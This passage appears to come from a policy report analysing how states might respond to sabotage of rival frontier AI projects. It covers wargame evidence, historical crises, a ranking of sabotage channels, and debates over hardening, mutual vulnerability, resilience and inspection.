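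Wargames come closer to real decisions because players must anticipate the other side's next move. Kreps and Schneider report that US decision-makers in crisis games have been more likely to ignore cyberattacks than to answer them with military force. In games described in The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018), players acting as leaders in Beijing preferred to wait, gather intelligence and lobby diplomatically. When the researchers put a similar crisis to 800 people online, 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% preferred escalatory offensive options.

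Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran a larger game in which 580 players faced a nuclear crisis. Players who knew hackers might be able to disable their nuclear weapons did not rush to use them first. The bigger danger came from players who had a way to hack the enemy's weapons and were too confident it would work. A state that thought it could safely cripple a rival's AI project might likewise take more risks than the victim would.

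Some games have dealt with AI itself, but they don't isolate the effect of physical sabotage. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants advised on a national security crisis involving AGI. Those who thought that the first country to develop AGI would gain a lasting advantage urged a more aggressive response. If real leaders thought the same way, they might ignore the firebreak, because losing the project would matter far more to them than the method of attack.

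Researchers should be able to test this on people closer to power by showing them the same loss at an AI project and varying only whether hackers, an insider or a bomb had caused it. The Institute for Security and Technology has already persuaded 111 experienced national security practitioners, many of them serving in the US government, to answer 70 questions about AI (*What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). In the results, published as *AI and the Future of National Security*, 54% expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China.

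### The cancelled air strike of June 2019

On June 20, 2019, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, an unmanned surveillance drone worth more than $100 million, and claimed responsibility. The Washington Post wrote that the United States had to choose between limited military strikes and less escalatory options. President Trump approved strikes on Iranian radar and missile sites and then called them off. He said he had learned that about 150 people would die, which he called "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone".

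The United States carried out a cyberattack on a database Iran used to plan attacks on oil tankers, according to press reports cited in the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber escalation* (2019). Iran did not visibly retaliate. *De-escalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology* notes that people in survey experiments tend to choose cyber options when they want to calm a military crisis.

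This episode counts against a simple version of the fifth premise, because Iran's attack was physical and openly acknowledged, and the United States still chose not to bomb. It doesn't settle whether there is a firebreak, because the cyberattack also killed nobody and did limited damage.

Six months later, rockets killed an American contractor in Iraq. The United States blamed a militia backed by Iran and bombed it. The militia's supporters then attacked the American embassy in Baghdad, and a few days later Trump had the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani killed. He had held back earlier, when the United States lost an expensive drone. Deaths may matter more to leaders than damage does, although the embassy attack and months of rising tension also pushed Trump to act.

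### How governments have responded to proxies

European governments have responded to Russian arson and sabotage mainly through the police and diplomacy. Besides prosecuting the people who started the fires, they have taken several steps against Russia itself:

- Britain expelled Russia's defence attaché in May 2024, shortly after prosecutors charged suspects over the London warehouse fire.
- Poland ordered Russia to close its consulate in Poznań in 2024, the one in Kraków after the Warsaw shopping centre investigation, and the one in Gdańsk after the railway explosion of November 2025.
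- The European Union imposed its first sanctions under a new programme against Russian sabotage and disinformation in December 2024.

Poland also assigned up to 10,000 soldiers to guard railways and other infrastructure inside the country after the explosion, but no European country has bombed Russia in response to arson. European governments may hold back because Russia has nuclear weapons and because most of the attacks did little damage. Nuclear weapons would also give the United States and China a reason for restraint, but a successful attack on a frontier AI project could be far more expensive than any of these fires.

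Even nuclear powers sometimes respond to an attack by using force against each other. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and two weeks later India fired missiles at sites in Pakistan, starting four days of fighting. India had not responded with force after gunmen from Pakistan killed 166 people in Mumbai in 2008, so the number of deaths doesn't explain the difference. By 2025 Indian leaders had promised to punish such attacks, and India had already bombed Pakistan in 2019 without starting a nuclear war.

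The Kashmir case is a warning to anyone planning to use proxies against an AI project. A fire meant to destroy electrical transformers could kill the workers on the night shift. The sponsor would then face a much angrier government than it had expected and have little control over what happened next.

### Why a victim may keep quiet

A government that traces an attack can keep the finding secret. In *Secret Wars* (2018), Austin Carson explains why rivals sometimes help keep each other's secrets. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly flew against American aircraft. American intelligence heard them speaking Russian on the radio, but the US government kept quiet because it feared the public would demand a wider war.

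Carson calls this collusion, although the two sides need not agree on anything. By staying silent, the victim avoids a public demand for revenge and the attacker avoids making the attack a public challenge. Another article for Good Authority says that victims of hacking also have strong reasons to hide it, and that talking privately makes it easier to avoid a spiral of retaliation.

An AI company also has commercial reasons to stay silent about an attack, since customers may leave if they think its systems are unsafe. But a rule US regulators adopted in 2023 requires listed companies to report a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, although the attorney general can allow a delay for national security reasons.

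A government can most easily stay silent about sabotage when outsiders can't see the damage. It could hide a spoiled training run for years, and could replace tampered power supplies without explaining why. It couldn't hide a burning data center, but it could call the fire an accident until it had decided how to respond. It could hardly do the same after a missile strike. Visible physical sabotage therefore carries a greater risk of escalation than hidden physical sabotage, even if both cause the same delay.

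Private messages can also deter further attacks. The New York Times reported in January 2025 that American officials had privately warned Russia that the United States would hold it responsible if one of the incendiary parcels caused mass casualties. Russia learned that the Americans had traced the plot, and neither side had to make a public threat it might feel obliged to carry out.

### Clear attribution can force a response or prevent the attack

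Karl Mueller divides the ways to prevent attacks on AGI projects into making the attacks fail, threatening to punish the attackers, and giving rivals reasons not to attack. According to the introduction to his chapter in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the threat of punishment is weaker against attacks that could stay covert. Missile strikes are the easiest to trace, so they are the most likely to force a government to respond and also the easiest to deter.

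Whether easier attribution makes clashes more common depends on how many attacks it deters. Suppose rivals sabotage AI projects ten times in a decade, victims trace 30% of the attacks, and one traced attack in five leads to an armed clash. The expected number of clashes is 10 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.6. If victims traced 90% of attacks and nothing else changed, the expected number would triple to 1.8. But if fear of exposure also cut the number of attacks to three, it would be 0.54, slightly below the original 0.6. Tripling the share of attacks that victims trace reduces clashes only if it deters more than two-thirds of attacks.

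The threat of retaliation could plausibly deter missile strikes, because attackers expect to be identified and may face a nuclear response. It seems less likely to deter arson. European governments have traced many fires to Russia, but Russia has continued the attacks, probably because it finds the punishments bearable.

A victim might also respond with sabotage of its own. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would be better off if they cooperated than if they sabotaged each other, but each does better by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does. If they play only once, both choose sabotage. In a longer contest they could punish each other's attacks, so either might hold back to avoid a cycle of retaliation. But if both believed AGI would soon settle the contest, they would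 have little reason to worry about later rounds.

Victims can make retaliation less urgent by limiting the damage an attack can do. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making American AI more resilient, partly to deter conflict. If a project can restart elsewhere within a week, its government has time to investigate before deciding how to respond.

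### Ranking the channels

The table ranks the channels from the mildest likely response to the strongest, assuming that the victim is a nuclear-armed state at peace with the attacker and has identified the sponsor:

| Channel | Likely response | How sure this is |
|---|---|---|
| Insider | Prosecution, expulsions and perhaps sanctions | Fairly sure, because governments usually treat recruited staff as spies or criminals, but no state is publicly known to have sabotaged an AI project this way |
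| Network | Indictments, sanctions and hacking in return | Fairly sure for limited damage, unsure for an attack that ruins a project |
| Hardware | Sanctions, bans on suppliers and sabotage in return | Unsure, because there are few public cases, and exploding equipment would provoke far more anger than faulty equipment |
| Proxy | Arrests, expulsions and sanctions, with force possible if people die | Fairly sure for fires without deaths, unsure after many deaths |
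| Military strike | Military retaliation, or at least a serious threat of it | Very sure that it ranks highest, less sure how far a nuclear-armed victim would go |

The top of the ranking is firm, but the order of insiders, hackers and tampered hardware below it could easily be wrong, because damage and publicity could matter more than the method. For example, a cyberattack that blacked out a city along with the data center might provoke a stronger response than a small fire at a substation.

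The fifth premise, that physical sabotage provokes a stronger response, is true of military strikes and of proxy attacks that kill people. There is little evidence that it holds for sabotage by insiders or equipment that quietly fails, which a state would probably try before using force. The ranking also assumes that the victim doesn't believe the attack has deprived it of a decisive lead in AI. No government has yet had to respond to such a loss.

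## Whether hardening software leaves only the dangerous options

If hardening software blocks the cheap, covert ways to sabotage an AI project, a rival that fears the project may have only overt and dangerous ways left. Some researchers therefore think a very secure project could make war more likely than a poorly secured one would. A few suggest deliberately keeping projects vulnerable.

### The "only missiles remain" argument

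Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the argument in *Against racing to AGI*. It runs as follows:

1. A frontier project uses large numbers of AIs to find and fix its own bugs, until even a state's top-priority hacking operations fail.
2. Tighter physical security and AI-assisted surveillance make covert sabotage increasingly difficult too.
3. A rival that wants to deter the project can then only threaten it with missiles.
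4. The rival makes a mistake. It wrongly believes that a particular data center is training the most advanced AI so far, perhaps because the other side has begun hiding its work. To keep its threat credible, it considers firing at the building and so risks nuclear war.

States could make the same mistake while hacking still worked, but it would matter much less. A state that hacks the wrong data center has wasted an operation and can stop, but it can't undo a missile strike.

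The weakest premise is that covert sabotage fails along with hacking, because a project can't completely close off insiders and hired proxies.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum partly anticipate this objection in a footnote, suggesting that partial hardening may be enough. Covert methods might fail only for some states, or they might still work but do too little damage. The first case seems less worrying, because most countries that couldn't recruit an insider or an arsonist in the United States also have no missiles that could reach it. The second is more serious, because a state that needs to delay a project by six months gains very little from a substation fire that delays it by eight days.

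A state with only missiles left also seems unlikely to use them. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. If he is right, the threat of missile strikes isn't credible, and a state whose cyberattacks are blocked might give up. Deterrence would then fail without any attack taking place, and the race would continue unrestrained.

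That would not reassure Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who think an AI race also raises the risk of nuclear war. They can't say whether a race or a deterrence regime raises it more, so they don't reject deterrence. But they expect deterrence to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will eventually let projects advance without huge data centers.

Hardening could also be dangerous because it makes models harder to steal. A state that can steal its rival's best model has less need to stop the rival from building it. Delaney gives this as one reason China might not resort to sabotage, although he notes that China might have too few chips to compete even with the same models. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

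Better security could therefore strengthen the motive for an attack while removing the milder options. In the earlier model of an attacker's choice, a state that valued stopping its rival at 300 turned to an insider once the project had hardened its network. If losing the chance to steal models raised that value to 350, the state would fire a missile instead.

### Keeping projects vulnerable on purpose

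Hendrycks and Khoja want rival projects to remain "visible and vulnerable to each other". They don't object to ordinary security, and their warning about escalation applies especially to a project that hardens itself and also refuses to negotiate or let outsiders see what it is doing. In their view, a state that hardened its project despite repeated warnings would confirm its hostile intentions. Hardening would also leave the state less money and time for research, so the threat of sabotage could slow a project even if nobody carried it out.

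In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each side to two sites for defence against long-range missiles. The idea was that a country able to shoot down most incoming missiles might dare to strike first. By the same reasoning, an AI project that nobody could sabotage might try to gain dominance.

Karl Mueller doubts that the nuclear case carries over. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that mutual vulnerability to nuclear weapons exists mainly because physics makes missile defence very difficult, and hardly at all because the United States wanted to be vulnerable. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty asked both sides to give up defences that would have worked badly anyway. Software defences might work well, so a state would give up much more by doing without them. The United States left the treaty in 2002, saying it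 needed protection from other countries and from terrorists. An AI project that stayed vulnerable to reassure China would also be exposed to other countries and terrorists.

Mueller also thinks it would be hard to make American AI vulnerable enough to reassure anyone. There is a lot of it, with many duplicate parts, and private companies own most of it. A company would have to explain to its customers why it had left its systems open to a foreign state.

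Delaney offers separate advice to people who favour mutual sabotage and people who want the United States to race ahead:

| | If you favour mutual sabotage | If you favour an American race |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Don't seek RAND's fifth level, so that rivals can see into projects and cyberattacks still work | Harden data centers before anyone attacks them |
| Sites | Build in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people | Invest in training spread over several sites |
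| Messages to China | Make China more aware of the dangers of a race | Threaten severe retaliation, but reassure China that the United States doesn't plan to crush it |

The advice to build in remote places fits the evidence that governments respond more strongly to deaths than to damage. But a state trying to deter an attack might instead place likely targets near civilians, which Mueller mentions as a way to make retaliation more believable. This would put the neighbours at risk to protect a data center, and few would agree to it.

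Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, described a task force of about 40 people from across the industry that aims to make the fifth level an option for American AI companies within three years, or by about May 2028. People who favour mutual sabotage would have a reason to hope that the companies didn't adopt it.

### Delaney's estimates

Whether vulnerability would keep the peace depends on what China and the United States would do with it. Delaney breaks this into three premises and gives a probability for each, assuming that the ones before it are true:

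| Premise | Probability | Probability that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% | 70% |
| China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months | 60% | 42% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a third world war | 60% | 25% |

The last column comes from multiplying the probabilities. If China expects to lose its power in 70 cases out of 100 and causes a long delay in 60% of those, that makes 42 cases. The United States backs down in 60% of those 42, or about 25. Delaney describes the premises as largely independent, but the multiplication doesn't require this, because each probability is already conditional on the earlier premises being true.

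These probabilities are one researcher's judgements, and the result is sensitive to small changes in them. Raising all three by ten percentage points would give 39%, and lowering them by ten points would give 15%.

The same figures imply about a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China severely sabotages American AI and the United States doesn't back down. People who worry about escalation should fear this outcome most.

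Delaney doesn't estimate how hardening would change that risk, but his figures can show what the change depends on. Suppose hardening pushed China towards more violent methods, and an angrier United States then backed down only 30% of the time. The chance of a standoff would fall below 17% only if hardening also cut the probability of severe sabotage from 60% to less than about 34%, a reduction of more than two-fifths. Even then, the remaining standoffs would probably be more violent.

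Delaney points out that even with accurate probabilities, the better policy would also depend on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a delay would help researchers make superintelligence safe, and how one values a future shared with China against one that the United States dominates. Someone who thinks safety is nearly impossible without a long pause might accept some risk of war to get one, while someone who thinks a few more months of research would make little difference has much less reason to.

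### The case for hardening anyway

The simplest argument for hardening is that a project can't choose who exploits its weaknesses. If it leaves a software flaw open so that China can sabotage it, Russian spies and criminal gangs can use the flaw as well. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from IAPS, the think tank where Delaney works, warns that sophisticated adversaries may want both to steal from AI data centers and to sabotage them.

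Theft could also defeat the purpose of mutual sabotage, which is to prevent anyone from developing dangerous AI recklessly. A thief might use a stolen model with fewer precautions than its developer would, and nobody can recall the copies. As Mazarr notes, the strategy that proposed MAIM also calls for keeping dangerous AI capabilities from spreading. Projects probably could not do that while leaving their networks open to foreign hackers.

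A project could, however, protect itself better against theft than against disruption. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a fifth-level data center that companies could build with proven technology to run finished models. It uses one-way data links, and its designers would prove mathematically that critical parts behave as intended. The software is fixed and few people may enter, so the design suits national security work better than ordinary business. It would also be a poor place to develop new models, since researchers change their code constantly.

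A company could keep its finished models in a secure facility and leave the power and cooling of its training sites exposed. This would make its models harder to steal while letting rivals delay the next model. But equipment left open to sabotage by the Chinese government would also be open to anyone else, including a terrorist or a former employee.

Weak security also makes sabotage tempting even when it is unlikely to succeed. Mueller observes that low odds of success deter an attack only if the attacker loses something by trying. A state that loses almost nothing by trying may as well continue. Frequent attempts would give both sides more chances to misread an accident or a third country's attack.

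Hardening can't stop every attack, so Gekker and colleagues want the United States to say in advance that it will respond. They recommend a detailed, mostly secret plan for officials and a shorter, less specific public statement. Responses such as sanctions and diplomatic measures would match the seriousness of the attack. Without a policy, the government might improvise after an attack and suffer the consequences of escalation without having prevented anything. They also warn that publicly calling AI projects strategic assets tells adversaries that the projects are valuable and possibly vulnerable.

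Wildeford and Delaney describe a much harsher version, in which the United States hardens its projects, hides its progress and commits itself to massive retaliation. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than mutual sabotage without agreed limits. The milder policy is more believable. No foreign government would expect the United States to start a major war over a burned transformer, so threatening one would deter few arsonists.

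### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China replace threats of sabotage with formal commitments not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also watch the other's progress closely, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and make its own AI harder to destroy. He calls the result "Resilient Equilibrium".

He interprets the Cold War differently from those who want to keep AI projects vulnerable. In his view, nuclear peace depended on each side's ability to survive a first strike and retaliate, and MAIM reverses this by making first strikes part of the system.

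Both readings are partly right, because the superpowers protected their missiles and left their cities exposed. The disagreement is over whether an AI project is more like the missiles or the cities. Protecting a project should calm both sides if it is mainly a way to survive and respond to attacks, but is alarming if the project is a bid to make the other side's weapons useless. A frontier project could be both, and a rival would have to guess which purpose mattered more to its owner.

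Mazarr's proposal relies on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment gives one side total dominance. If a project automated its own research and pulled far ahead within months, a promise not to attack it would be very hard to keep. Mazarr accepts that promises alone wouldn't overcome the distrust between the two governments, and that leaders who expected a sudden change might act on that belief even if they were wrong.

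Another problem is that he recommends both concealing parts of the AI industry and learning as much as possible about China's. If both countries did this, each would be trying to see what the other was hiding. Concealment also leads to the mistaken missile strike in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's example. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter for Kreps and colleagues, considers uncertainty about rivals' progress more dangerous than the arrival of AGI.

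Spare capacity and backup sites don't require secrecy. Mueller thinks many such measures pose little or no threat to a rival, though they make a project less efficient. He also considers better attribution desirable under any strategy. The resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend isn't meant to win the race or slow it down. A project that wants protection without frightening its rivals should therefore fund ways to survive attacks before it funds secrecy.

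### Inspection instead of sabotage

A state that fears a rival's AI project wants to know what the project is doing and to be able to stop it. At present, the state has to spy to get that information. Inspectors could provide the same information with the project's consent, so a project could be hard to damage and still let rivals see what it is doing.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest checking where chips are located and inspecting data centers with the help of AI. They expect these measures to eventually supplement spying and sabotage, but doubt that states will hurry to accept them without the threat of sabotage. Delaney recommends researching inspection methods whether one favors mutual sabotage or a race, because either side may later want an agreement that it can check.

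Inspecting AI is harder than inspecting nuclear sites. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, point out that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would need to see a country's military and commercial secrets. They propose instead that leading states and companies form a kind of cartel, whose members would make military AI recognisable, for example by running it on distinct hardware. This might reassure a government worried about weapons, but it would not reveal whether a civilian company had begun to automate its own research, which is what Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter.

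Governments also fear that inspectors will help an attacker. Iran gave this reason when it suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the 2025 bombing. Hardening could make inspection easier to accept, because a project that could survive an attack would lose less if an inspector passed on the layout of its buildings. Security and openness may therefore support each other, although people who argue for keeping projects vulnerable treat protection mainly as a threat.

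Inspectors can report a violation but can't stop it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think penalties would have to be very strong, since a state might gain a decisive advantage by cheating, and they find few concrete proposals beyond severe economic sanctions. The United States could cut off China's supply of advanced chips, but China has no equally direct way to stop an American project, so it would probably want to keep some means of sabotage in reserve. Inspection would then make sabotage rarer and better informed, but wouldn't completely replace it.

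Both sides would also need a reason to sign. In RAND's game-theory model, cooperation becomes possible once the United States and China take account of dangers that grow over time, such as misuse and loss of control. A government that sees AI only as a contest with its rival would have less reason to let inspectors in.

Companies could have the option of fifth-level security by 2028, but the United States and China have not agreed on any inspections of frontier projects. A project that hardened before inspections began would be difficult to sabotage and, until then, difficult to see into. A rival that misjudged the project's progress in that period would have few ways to discover the mistake and few mild ways to act on its fears.
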